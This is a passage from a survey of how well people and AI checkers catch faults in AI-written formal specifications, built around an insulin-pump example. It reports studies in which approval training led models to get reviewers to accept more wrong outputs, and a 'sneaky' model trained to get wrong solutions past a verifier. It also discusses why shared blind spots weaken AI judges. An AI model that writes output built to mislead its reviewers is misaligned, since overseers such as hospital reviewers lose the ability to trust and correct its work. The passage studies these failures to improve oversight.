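*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) gave 62 adults a task that resembles a safety review. The specifications were in signal temporal logic, a language for conditions on quantities that change over time, such as the pump's rules about glucose. Each participant saw a grid on which a blue team plays capture the flag, and a specification that restricts the team's moves. They had to say whether every plan that obeys the specification wins. A specification is too weak if some plan obeys it and loses, and too strong if no plan can obey it. The rules of the game determined what the specification was meant to achieve, so every case had a right answer, and participants earned 67 cents for each one they got right.

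On average, participants got 45 per cent right. Random guessing among the three possible answers would have given 33 per cent, but answering "valid" every time would have averaged about 50 per cent, because half of the specifications were valid.

Participants tended to judge specifications valid. Most of their answers about valid specifications were right, but most of their answers about specifications that allowed a losing plan were wrong. Some of those wrong answers may have been "no plan can obey it", which would still reject the specification, so participants probably accepted fewer faulty specifications than the share of wrong answers suggests. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped once they found a plan that wins, when they needed to look for one that loses. A reviewer would make the same mistake by checking the pump's sensor-reading rule only against an ordinary dose.

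Participants who knew more about formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was modest (0.28), and scores varied widely even among the 13 who knew the field well. Those 13 were also very confident, and just as confident when they were wrong as when right. A hospital therefore couldn't use an expert's confidence to decide which approvals to check again.

Translating the formula into English or drawing it as a decision tree didn't detectably improve accuracy either, although participants preferred the English version. The difficulty therefore can't have come only from unfamiliar symbols. The specifications were also short, at 17 to 49 symbols each.

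These participants were new to the game, and even formal methods researchers rarely check specifications by hand. An engineer who has worked on pumps for years would presumably do better. There is little data on how much better, because researchers have usually assumed that people can read formulas rather than tested whether they can. Siu and colleagues examined 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people could interpret specifications in temporal logic, and none had tested the claim on anyone but its own authors.

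Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, tested the narrower skill of saying what a formula means. They used linear temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. The project began after two of them attended a research talk where the speaker made a mistake while introducing the logic and nobody in a fairly knowledgeable audience noticed. The test formulas were very short and described a panel with three lights or a toy locomotive.

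| Participants | Wrong when putting a formula into English | Wrong when writing a formula from English |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

Most of the researchers worked at least partly in formal methods, and they still misread about one formula in seven. If a specification had ten clauses of this difficulty and mistakes were independent, a reader with the same error rate would understand all ten correctly only about 20 per cent of the time. The true figure is probably higher because real specifications repeat the same patterns, but the chance of misreading at least one clause still grows as specifications get longer.

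Some of the misreadings would keep a reader from noticing that a specification is too weak. In this logic, a formula that doesn't begin with "always" applies only to the first moment. One test formula meant that if the red light is on at the start, it is on again three steps later. Four researchers and four of the students who were thinking aloud read a formula like this as a rule for all times. Greenman and colleagues found that readers more often added a missing "always" or "eventually" than overlooked one that was there. If an author model left "for every time t" out of the pump's rule, the rule would restrict only a dose given at the moment the pump is switched on. Many reviewers would probably read the rule as if the missing words were there and approve it.

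Other misreadings would lead people to miss that a specification is too strong. The formula "x until y" requires y to happen eventually, but about half of the 57 students thought it allowed x to go on forever.

Siu and colleagues reanalysed another part of this data, in which participants judged whether a sequence of events satisfied a formula. Those participants did better than the capture-the-flag players, partly because they had training and only two possible answers. But they too seemed to have more trouble with sequences that broke the formula, and in one of the three groups their answers on those sequences weren't significantly better than chance.

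Older studies of Z, another specification language, suggest why a specification for a medical device might be harder to check than one for a panel of lights. As Siu and colleagues describe them, computer scientists trained in Z fell back on everyday reasoning when a formula mentioned things in the real world. Similarly, a diabetes specialist, who knows what a safe dose looks like, might read that knowledge into a formula that doesn't state it. In the Z studies, years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did.

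Having people write the most important specifications themselves, as some suggest, would not guarantee that they are correct. When asked to write very short formulas, the researchers got 28 per cent wrong. They had no tools to check the meaning and little reason to spend long on an unpaid survey, so careful authors would do better. But specifications written by people still can't be assumed correct when judging those written by models.

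### Reviewing what models write

The experiment closest to a review of AI-written specifications concerns assertions, which are conditions that must hold at a given point as a program runs. They resemble postconditions but are usually easier to read. Kaufman (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions of varying quality. The programmers correctly classified 74 per cent of the correct assertions and 49 per cent of the incorrect ones, and they reported similar confidence in both kinds of judgement.

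If each judgement is treated as a decision to accept or reject, these programmers accepted 74 per cent of correct assertions and 51 per cent of incorrect ones. Review of this quality removes little risk. If 20 per cent of the assertions were wrong beforehand, about 15 per cent of the accepted ones would still be wrong. Like the capture-the-flag players, the programmers leaned towards accepting.

An audit can find errors without showing how many it misses. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, collected 12,504 formal specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean, and had AI models write programs that provably meet them. An AI had translated many of the specifications from one language to another, and a second AI had compared the translations with the originals. The researchers then read five randomly chosen successful results for each language and source. They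 found roughly 9 per cent of the specifications too weak and another 15 per cent poorly translated.

So about a quarter of the specifications behind these verified programs did not match what was originally meant. The sample was small, probably a little over a hundred results, and it was skewed because it included only successes. A specification that is too weak is easier to satisfy and so more likely to be included, while one that no program can satisfy is always left out. Some of the weak specifications came from the original sources rather than the translation. The audit shows that human readers can find faults that an automated comparison did not catch. It doesn't give a miss rate, because that requires knowing in advance which specifications are wrong, as Siu and colleagues did.

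### Whether better authors weaken review

Many programmers say that AI-written code is harder to review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) collects complaints that faults are harder to see in polished code, that the code comes with no explanation and no human author to ask for one, and that reviewers can't keep up with the amount. These are opinions, and they don't separate the effects of several causes. A reviewer worn out by volume would miss more errors even if the code were no more convincing than before.

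Capability and approval training are separate possible causes, but a newer model often has more of both, so comparing an old release with a new one can't separate their effects. An experiment has to keep the model the same and change the reward to isolate approval training, and compare stronger and weaker models that have had the same training to isolate capability.

No published experiment with people as reviewers of specifications seems to have isolated the effect of model capability. Siu and colleagues and Greenman and colleagues varied neither capability nor training. Kaufman varied the quality of what the programmers read, but not the capability or training of the model behind it.

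A 2024 study by Wen and colleagues provided the first direct evidence on whether training a model for human approval weakens human review, because it varied the training and kept the underlying model the same. In one task, a small language model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its answer. In the other, a small coding model wrote a Python program for a competition-style problem. People judged each model's output from before and after training, without knowing which version had produced it.

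Wen and colleagues hired 35 reviewers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge answers to the questions, and gave them three minutes per answer. They hired 10 computer science or electronic engineering students who knew Python to judge the programs, and gave them ten minutes per program, in which they could write and run test cases. All the reviewers had passed a training phase and earned more for correct judgements. Each task used 250 problems whose right answers the researchers knew.

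The rewards imitated human approval. For the questions, one reward model was trained on people's judgements of answers and arguments, and the other on users' choices between two models' replies on a public website. There weren't enough human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so Wen and colleagues rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. They based this rule on their reviewers, whom they had observed writing an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward's correlation with the reviewers' judgements was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between reviewers.

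| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Reviewers' wrong judgements, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of answers | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, website preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

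Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The middle column of percentages counts both approving wrong output and rejecting correct output as mistakes. For one version of the question task, the reviewers ended up wrong more than half the time.

The last column shows the miss rate, which rose by about 60 per cent for programs. Because correctness barely changed, the share of output that was both wrong and accepted would rise by about as much. A more capable model would have had to cut its error rate by about 38 per cent to offset this.

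Neither harder problems nor less diligent reviewing explains the higher miss rate after the model was trained. Wen and colleagues calculated the rate only on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, and reviewers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, against 540). Nine of the ten program reviewers did worse on these programs, although with so few people the result only just reached statistical significance.

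Wen and colleagues also trained comparison models on a better reward, which paid only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. People judged their output on 160 of the problems. Correctness rose, human approval rose only slightly or fell, and the miss rate increased much less than with the approval-like rewards. For programs, the reviewers' confidence also matched the truth better. This comparison matters more than the headline figures, because it suggests that the harm came from what the reward measured, and not from further training as such. (Wang and colleagues also rewarded correctness, but they didn't measure whether it changed how often reviewers miss an error.)

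The findings are now in dispute. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in the study's code. They argue that the bugs made the training unrealistic and unusually easy for a model to exploit, and may account for a significant part of the results. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They accept that training on human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead people, but doubt that the original study demonstrates it.

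The dispute seems to be mostly about why the trained models misled people, since reviewers did approve more of those models' wrong outputs. Motivated reviewers who have ten minutes and can run tests can therefore still approve wrong output if it has few obvious faults. It is much less certain that ordinary approval training produces such output, because the one corrected experiment did not find that it does. The models were also small by today's standards, and the reward for programs never included a human judgement.

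*Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers some support for the general worry. After training on human feedback, the share of a model's answers that received the top satisfaction rating rose sharply to more than 80 per cent, and four kinds of misleading language became more common in a test about products for sale. But this study also varied training rather than capability, and it counted misleading language without checking whether it led anyone to accept a falsehood they would otherwise have caught.

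### Persuading people who aren't reviewing

Studies of persuasion use much newer models and many more people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy before and after discussing it by text with an AI or a human. Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen and researched the topics, moved opinions by 8.3 percentage points compared with a neutral chat. AI moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and AI raised donations by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

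This is weak evidence about technical review. A person who changes their mind about a policy or donates 20 pence hasn't made an error that a test could expose. Nobody asked the participants to find faults, and missing one had no consequences. A reviewer of the pump's specification has a definite question to answer, can try the rule on cases, and can spend days doing so. The AI in these experiments also had instructions to persuade, whereas an author model's task is to write a faithful specification.

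A hospital also can't learn from these experiments whether a stronger author model is more persuasive than a weaker one, because Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with people. The several AI models they used differ in both capability and training, so the experiments can't separate the effects of the two. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments by Hackenburg and others, published in 2025, the amount of factual content mattered more than model size. If the same were true of review, a model's habits of explanation might matter more than its general capability, but those experiments were also about opinions.

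Two of the results may still carry over. Participants were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and the share of inaccurate claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly participants felt that their partner had made things up. A specialist reading about her own field should do better, but parts of an explanation of the pump's proof would lie outside it.

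The AI also wrote much more than the debaters, about 294 words per message compared with fewer than 60. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached in the meantime. Across the experiments, the number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones. A hospital could easily limit the length of the explanation that comes with a specification, but nobody has shown that this would help reviewers.

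The effect on opinions also mostly faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again, typically ten months later. This fading would help a hospital only if the hospital reviewed the specification again before relying on it.

### Whether explanations help

An explanation can help a reviewer understand a specification or simply make them more willing to accept it. Kaufman tested this by showing programmers assertions with plain-language explanations. Overall, the explanations didn't improve the programmers' judgements. Poor explanations made the programmers more confident and reduced their odds of judging correctly by about 42 per cent. With that reduction, a programmer who would otherwise be right half the time would be right about 37 per cent of the time.

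These results give less reason to expect that an author model's clear explanation will usually lead the reviewer to the fault. They also fit the results of Siu and colleagues, whose participants liked the English versions of the specifications but didn't judge them any more accurately. In both cases, people found the material easier to accept or read but were no better at spotting its faults.

Other work on explanations mostly measures trust. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) varied how much explanation came with an AI's recommendations about code, and found that participants followed the recommendations most often when the explanations were moderately detailed. The researchers checked the recommendations beforehand to keep their accuracy constant, so the experiment can't show whether explanations help people reject bad advice. *Non-programmers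 Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) cites earlier evidence that even incorrect explanations make people rely more on an AI's recommendations. To counter over-reliance, it encouraged participants to distrust the AI and paid them for doing so.

None of these experiments tests the explanations that the critics worry about most, which are accurate and easy to follow but mislead by leaving something out. The explanation of the pump's sensor-reading rule was one of these. A poor explanation in Kaufman's sense is one that a careful judge would mark down. If more capable models write fewer poor explanations, the harm Kaufman measured should shrink. But an explanation like the one for the pump could still mislead a reviewer, and a rating of its quality might not reveal the problem.

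## Checks that do not depend on how convincing a specification looks

The hospital could check the insulin pump formula without using the author model's explanation, so a misleading explanation couldn't affect the result. It could run the formula on cases, search for dangerous pumps that satisfy it, or compare it with a formula from another model. If such checks catch most wrong specifications, the author model's persuasiveness matters much less. But each check needs its own source of information about what the hospital wants, and an error will go undetected if that source has the same gap as the specification.

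### Running the specification on hidden examples

A diabetes specialist can write down cases with known answers. For example, the pump must not give a dose that takes a patient's blood glucose from 80 to 50 while the sensor shows 90. A program then evaluates the formula on each case. The sensor-reading rule allows this dose, so it fails, however good the explanation that comes with it. The specialist should hide the cases from the model that writes the specification, because the model could otherwise write a rule that gives the right answers for those cases but few others.

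Examples reveal only the faults they happen to touch. If a fault shows up in a fraction p of randomly chosen cases, the chance that n cases all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A fault that affects one case in a thousand has about a 61 per cent chance of going undetected in a test of 500 cases. A specialist who picks unusual patients is more likely to find faults, but only in the conditions she thinks of. If none of the patients in the examples is already going to fall below 70, the causal rule passes.

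Some benchmarks instead hide a complete reference specification from the model. In CLEVER, which Amster and colleagues describe, the model must prove that its specification is equivalent to the hidden one. Such a proof is a far more thorough check than any set of examples, but it requires a faithful specification to compare against, and a hospital that already had one wouldn't need a model to write it.

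Tests that a model writes for its own program are a poor substitute for hidden examples. In *FCP*, Shashank (2026) gave three Claude models ten requests for small programs, each with a planted contradiction. The models wrote between 18 and 745 tests for each program. Every program passed its own tests but violated the request. Some violation was unavoidable because the requests were contradictory, but the tests did not reveal it, since they encoded the same choice as the program. Up to 212 of the 745 tests that one model wrote for a checkout program failed on the other models' versions, so tests are more informative when they come from a different author.

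### Dangerous programs and empty rules

A checker can also look for a program that satisfies the specification but is plainly wrong. Amster and colleagues cite AlphaVerus, a system that tries to write a trivial program that satisfies each specification. This exposes the flaw in the sorting specification, which a program that always returns an empty list satisfies.

For the pump, the hospital should look for the most dangerous program that the rule allows rather than a trivial one, because a pump that never delivers insulin ought to satisfy the safety specification. One dangerous example is a pump that gives as much insulin as it can whenever the rule permits. Under the sensor-reading rule, this pump gives a simulated patient a huge dose as soon as the sensor reads 70. Under the causal rule, it saves the dose for a patient whose glucose is going to fall below 70 anyway.

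This search also finds a fault in the repaired rule, which allows a dose when glucose is below the limit if the dose lowers it by no more than 2 mg/dL. The rule compares each dose with what would happen without that dose. Ten doses that each lower glucose by 2 mg/dL therefore all pass, but together they take a patient from 65 to 45, which people can see is wrong without reading the formula.

The result depends on the simulated patient. If the simulator and the specification share the false assumption that insulin stops acting after ten minutes, the dangerous pump will look safe.

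Another automatic check looks for vacuous specifications, which hold without constraining anything. A specification can be vacuous because the condition that triggers a rule can never occur, or because the assumptions already guarantee the conclusion. If the pump's specification assumed that the patient's glucose always stays above 70, every pump would satisfy it. Software can check for this without the request or anyone's judgement, by searching for a behaviour that meets the assumptions and triggers the rule, or proving that none exists.

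In a hardware example from Shashank, a model formalising the requirements for a data queue turned the usage rule "the producer shall not push while full" into an assumption. Two of its properties could then never be triggered, and the vacuity check found both. But an assumption can remove protection without making a rule vacuous. If the pump's specification assumed that patients never exercise, the rule would still restrict many doses, so the check would find nothing wrong.

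### Comparing independently written specifications

Two models can independently formalise the same request. A solver then searches for a behaviour that one specification allows and the other forbids. If it finds such a behaviour, at least one specification does not match the request.

Shashank tested this on four hardware designs, with two Claude Sonnet 5.5 agents formalising the requirements of each. All 45 disagreements between the agents came from a real error. The agents agreed 11 times, but 2 of those times they were wrong because they took an ambiguous sentence about turn-taking too literally. These numbers are small, but they suggest that disagreement is a more reliable sign of error than agreement is of correctness.

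The agents disagreed so often that the comparison leaves a lot of work for people. Shashank compared several rules for accepting a formalised requirement (a "reading") without human review. For each rule, the table shows how many of 104 readings it accepted on correct designs and how many of 244 violations it wrongly certified on faulty ones.

| Rule for accepting a requirement | Readings accepted, out of 104 | Violations certified, out of 244 |
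|---|---|---|
| The design provably meets one agent's reading | 92 | 56 |
| The design provably meets both readings | 77 | 10 |
| The readings agree wherever all other requirements hold, and the design provably meets those too | 31 | 0 |
| The readings agree everywhere | 7 | 0 |

The two rules that certified no violations left at least 70 per cent of the readings for a person to check.

Agreement was less informative in the programming tasks. In nine of the ten, all three models resolved the planted contradiction in the same way. Shashank's full protocol, which combines the comparison with vacuity and other checks, certified 3 of the 33 violations in the programs. Those 3 were in one task, where both formal readings and all three programs had resolved an ambiguity the same way. The models all came from one company, so models from different companies might disagree more often.

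In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers independently implement the same missile-defence specification and found that their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would by chance. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. Of a million test inputs, 429 made at least two programs fail, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake was to compute the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them. It occurred in all three programming languages and with several agents.

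Taking a majority vote among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. More than half of the original average came from one bad program that failed 10,469 times, so the benefit over a typical program was smaller. The worst group of three failed 419 times. Voting removes mistakes that only one author makes but keeps those that most authors share. These were programs, but the same limit applies to specifications. If two models both write rules that ignore insulin still active from earlier doses, comparing the rules won't reveal the omission.

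### Asking the requester about concrete cases

When two specifications disagree, the hospital can judge a case on which they differ, as TiCoder's users do for programs. *Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026) describes ARTEMIS, a system built around such judgments. A language model splits a requirement into parts and writes several candidate translations of each part in a restricted form of English, which software converts into temporal logic. ARTEMIS then shows the user a trace, a short sequence of system states, and the user decides whether to allow it. Each decision eliminates the candidates that conflict with it.

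To ask few questions, ARTEMIS looks for a trace t that maximises

min(number of candidates that allow t, number that forbid t)

Ideally, each answer removes half of the remaining candidates, so n candidates need about log₂(n) questions. In an example about when an autopilot should pull an aircraft up, choosing among nine candidates took three questions, while an earlier method might have needed eight. The saving disappears if no two candidates allow the same trace, because an answer may then eliminate only one candidate.

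An older system, nl2spec, also breaks the translation into parts but shows the user a formula for each part as well as the full formula. Mendoza and colleagues point out that checking even partial formulas can be as hard as writing them. Studies of human readers also give little reason to rely on such checks.

Suppose the hospital has three candidates: the strict rule, the causal rule and the repaired rule with its margin of 2. The hospital allows the very small dose for the patient who has just exercised, which eliminates the strict rule, and refuses the large dose, which eliminates the causal rule. The questions stop because only the repaired rule remains. But neither question involved repeated doses, and under the repaired rule the pump can still use them to take the patient to 45.

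Questions of this kind help users choose the best candidate, but even the best candidate may not be faithful. Mendoza and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash generate up to 1,000 candidates for each of 218 requirements, from areas such as ventilators, aircraft and robots. For 14 per cent of the requirements, no candidate matched any interpretation that experts considered plausible. Newer models would presumably do better. When the researchers measured how many questions users would need, they added the experts' specifications to the candidates so that a plausible one was always available.

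They also simulated the users, whose answers always followed an expert's specification. Real users make mistakes, and an efficient set of questions doesn't include repeats that would catch them. Choosing among 1,000 candidates takes about ten questions. If a person answers one question in twenty wrongly, the chance of at least one mistake in ten questions is about 40 per cent, and a single mistake can eliminate the only faithful candidate. Asking the most important questions again in a different form would reduce this risk.

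A contradiction in the request can also produce useful questions, even before there is a candidate. In one of Shashank's requests, shipping had to be free from $50, and adding items could never lower the total charge. Under the shipping rule, a $49.99 basket costs $54.98 with shipping, and a $50.00 basket costs $50.00. The software found this pair automatically, so the shop could decide which requirement to relax.

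### Describing the specification without seeing the request

Having people answer these questions is expensive. The obvious automatic alternative is to show a model the request and the specification and ask whether they agree. Agarwal and colleagues tested this approach and found that a judge can miss about a quarter of faulty specifications. Amster and colleagues think that seeing the request biases the judge, because a model that has just read "sort a list" is primed to read the specification as describing sorting.

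Their tool, claimcheck, therefore uses back-translation, which means putting a formal specification back into plain language. One model describes the specification in English without seeing the request. A second model, the judge, compares that description with the request without seeing the specification. In one example, the request is to remove the first element of an array. The specification says

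a[0..a.Length − 1] = c[..]

which means that the result c contains everything except the last element of a. The first model describes it that way, and the judge then has to compare only "first" with "last".

Amster and colleagues tested claimcheck on 3,234 request-specification pairs: 362 in Dafny, 1,296 in Lean, 920 in Isabelle and 656 in Rocq. The Dafny pairs come from textbook programs, and the others from university mathematics competitions. Most of the unfaithful pairs contain a fault introduced by a fixed rule, such as negating a statement, changing a constant or replacing "for all" with "there exists".

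If every edited specification were wrong, a judge could score well just by spotting edits. Amster and colleagues therefore also made 1,029 edits that preserve the meaning, such as adding a clause that is always true. In Dafny and Lean, software had to prove each edited version equivalent to the original. In Isabelle and Rocq, the edits follow logical rules that always preserve meaning.

Each method's score is the average of the share of faithful specifications it accepts and the share of unfaithful ones it rejects. Guessing would score 50. With Claude Haiku 4.5 writing the descriptions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judging them, claimcheck scored between 87.9 and 93.1 in the four languages. Those scores were 8.2 to 9.8 points higher than the same judge's scores when it was given the request and the specification directly. Part of the gain came from giving claimcheck's judge a list of which edits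 are harmless and which mismatches to look for. When the direct judge had the same list, claimcheck's advantage was 4.2 to 6.0 points.

Most of that remaining advantage comes from accepting more faithful specifications rather than catching more wrong ones. The rates below are calculated from the published averages and rejection rates. The last column is m/a, where lower is better.

| Language and method | Faithful accepted (a) | Unfaithful accepted (m) | m/a |
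|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny, direct judge with list | 85.5% | 7.7% | 0.09 |
| Dafny, claimcheck | 91.7% | 5.5% | 0.06 |
| Lean, direct judge with list | 70.5% | 4.1% | 0.06 |
| Lean, claimcheck | 87.4% | 11.6% | 0.13 |

In Dafny, claimcheck is better than the direct judge on both measures. In Lean, claimcheck scores higher overall but misses almost three times as many wrong specifications, and the odds that an accepted one is wrong more than double. A hospital that cares mainly about avoiding wrong approvals should prefer the direct judge in Lean, even though it would have to look into many more false alarms.

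Amster and colleagues' ablations, which changed one part of the method at a time, support hiding the request from the first model. When that model saw the request, the share of unfaithful specifications that claimcheck caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 points, while the share of faithful ones it accepted stayed the same or rose. The descriptions apparently drifted towards what was requested. Showing the judge the specification alongside the description also lowered the overall score by 1.4 to 4.5 points.

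The comparison of judges is the most relevant to capability. In these runs, claimcheck's judge could also see the specification. The table gives the range of scores across the four languages.

| Judge | Direct | Direct, with list | claimcheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.7–75.1 | 54.3–80.3 | 77.9–83.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.7–69.0 | 69.7–84.0 | 82.0–87.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.6–84.0 | 83.0–88.9 | 83.5–91.7 |
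| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 91.4–94.8 | 92.2–95.6 | 92.8–96.1 |

Claimcheck helped the weaker judges most. Gemini 3.7 Flash compared the request and the specification directly so well that claimcheck added almost nothing once the model had the list. A better judge can evidently work out what a formula means even when it knows what the formula is supposed to mean. If checkers keep improving in this way, they may offset some of the growing persuasiveness of the models that write specifications. But skill at this task isn't the same as general capability, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to run without its reasoning mode.

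These results are also weak evidence about the errors that a strong author model would leave. Negations of the right statement made up 92 per cent of the unfaithful specifications in Isabelle and 83 per cent in Rocq, and a capable author would rarely write one. All the specifications were short, and none came with an explanation defending it. Amster and colleagues cite one comparison that used real errors from a model, in specifications labelled by hand. In that comparison, back-translation did worse than direct judging, scoring 0.65 compared with 0.85 on a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms. That study used DeepSeek-V3, a much older model, in every role.

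The pump example shows which errors this method could miss, however capable the judge is. A description of the sensor-reading rule would say that the pump gives insulin only when the sensor reads at least 70. A good judge should notice the error, because the hospital asked about the patient's glucose after the dose. A description of the causal rule would say that no dose lowers a patient's glucose below 70 if it would otherwise have stayed above 70. The judge would probably accept this, as a human reviewer might, because the danger is missing from both the hospital's request and the description.

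### Blind spots that the author and the checker share

A checking model helps only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the author. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are on multiple-choice questions. Simply counting how often two models agree would be misleading, because accurate models agree whenever both are right. Their measure, CAPA, corrects for this:

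κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models of the same accuracy would agree if their mistakes were independent. If two models each answer 90 per cent of four-option questions correctly, by chance both would be right on 81 per cent of questions and would choose the same wrong answer on about 0.3 per cent. If they actually agree on 90 per cent, κ is about 0.46, where 0 means they agree no more often than they would by chance. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to every option.

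Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend, but the study didn't establish its cause. Goel and colleagues also found that AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. The study didn't test free-form writing, so it can't show directly that models share blind spots when they write specifications.

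*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern across over 350 models. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, but accurate models shared many even when different companies had built them.

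More recent models show the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation ρ, Hossain and colleagues estimate the equivalent number of independent judges as

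n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

which gives about 1.4 for these three.

The errors of frontier models were much less correlated with those of small open-weight models, at only 0.07, so a weaker checker might be useful because it makes different mistakes. In a rough calculation with one frontier judge as the author and a second as its checker, an error rate of 8 per cent and a correlation of 0.56 mean that the checker would miss about 60 per cent of the author's errors. If its errors were independent of the author's, it would miss 8 per cent. An open-weight checker with the average error rate of 34 per cent would miss about 45 per cent.

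The weaker checker would also reject about a third of the author's correct work, compared with under 4 per cent for the frontier model, so its ratio m/a is slightly worse, at 0.68 compared with 0.62. It would be a reasonable choice if the hospital can tolerate many false alarms, but it would not make the accepted specifications more reliable. These numbers come from judging responses and could be quite different for specifications.

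Adding more checkers has limited value for the same reason. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families carried about as much information as two independent ones, and that judges beyond the fifth added almost nothing. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 per cent correctly.

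Disagreement within a panel can still reveal errors that a majority vote misses. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the legal questions, so in about 90 per cent of the cases where the majority was wrong, some model had the right answer. A hospital that investigated every objection would catch many more errors, but it would also spend time on mistaken objections and would still miss errors that every model shares.

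### Training the author to be easy to check

Besides improving the checks, developers can train author models to write text that is easier to check. In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with grade-school mathematics problems. They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. They rewarded a larger model in a "helpful" role for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and in a "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that it accepted. They then trained the verifier on both kinds of solution and repeated the cycle. As training continued, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful model's solutions and worse at judging the sneaky model's.

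Unlike in approval training, the helpful model gets no reward for a wrong solution, however convincing it is. But this method depends on knowing the right answers during training. If the people judging the pump's specifications overlooked repeated small doses, training would reward a clear, easily checked rule that allows such doses.

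## Whether results on programs carry over to safety

Most of the measured error and miss rates come from short programs and theorems for which somebody already knew the right answer. A hospital that wants an insulin pump, or a company that gives an AI agent access to its records, may have no such answer to check a specification against. The more their requests resemble programming exercises, the better the measurements apply to them.

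### Systems with a clean specification

Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* argues that for most systems nobody can write a precise and coherent formal specification. According to the paper, the most useful specifications tend to use fairly simple mathematics, be easy to reason about, and describe what happens at a clear boundary between the system and its surroundings. Designers and users also tend to agree that the system should match these specifications, which change little when the system does. Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels (the small cores of some operating systems) have specifications like this, and they are also the systems that people have succeeded in verifying.

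The PDF format was hard to specify even though it has a maintained standard and many working readers. Galois spent several years trying to formalise it, but the result neither matched what real PDF readers do nor settled what they should do. Every reader tries to open damaged files, and each repairs them a little differently, so for most files in a large collection nobody could say whether they were good or bad. Galois's clients also often couldn't say whether a specification should allow some behaviour, because they had never thought about that situation. Since "even Claude can't tell us what to want", using AI to make proofs easier to write doesn't solve this problem.

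An error rate measures mistakes only in the behaviours that the requester has decided on, so a better author model could reduce it to zero without resolving any of the undecided cases.

*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* gives a rough idea of how common such cases are in a medical device. Claude Sonnet 4.6 formalised each of 64 safety requirements for a haemodialysis machine several times, and a solver checked whether the versions meant the same thing. For 12 requirements, or 19 per cent, they did not. One requirement gave a temperature range of 33 to 40°C, and the versions differed on whether 33 and 40 themselves were allowed.

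The model then reworded the 12 requirements until its versions agreed, and a person saw the new wording only afterwards. Agreement shows that the model interprets the new wording consistently, but not that the wording matches what the manufacturer meant. The method also finds an ambiguity only if it makes the model's versions differ.

### Writing "harm" as a formula

What counts as "harm" is unclear in nearly every case, whereas a temperature range is unclear only at a few points near its ends. Harm also has few of the features on Galois's list. The effects of an AI system's actions spread without a clear boundary, and people disagree about which are harmful.

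Researchers have nevertheless proposed formal definitions. In 2022, Jonathan Richens, Rory Beard and Daniel Thompson defined the harm of an action by comparing its outcome with the outcome of a default action, such as giving no treatment. In its basic form, if y is the actual outcome, y₀ the outcome under the default, and U a measure of how good an outcome is for the person, then

harm = the average of max(0, U(y₀) − U(y))

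The formula averages over what might have happened under the default, given what did happen. This handles the case where the pump's causal rule failed. If a patient's blood glucose would have fallen to 65 without insulin but falls to 40 with it, the patient is worse off than under the default, so the formula counts the dose as harmful.

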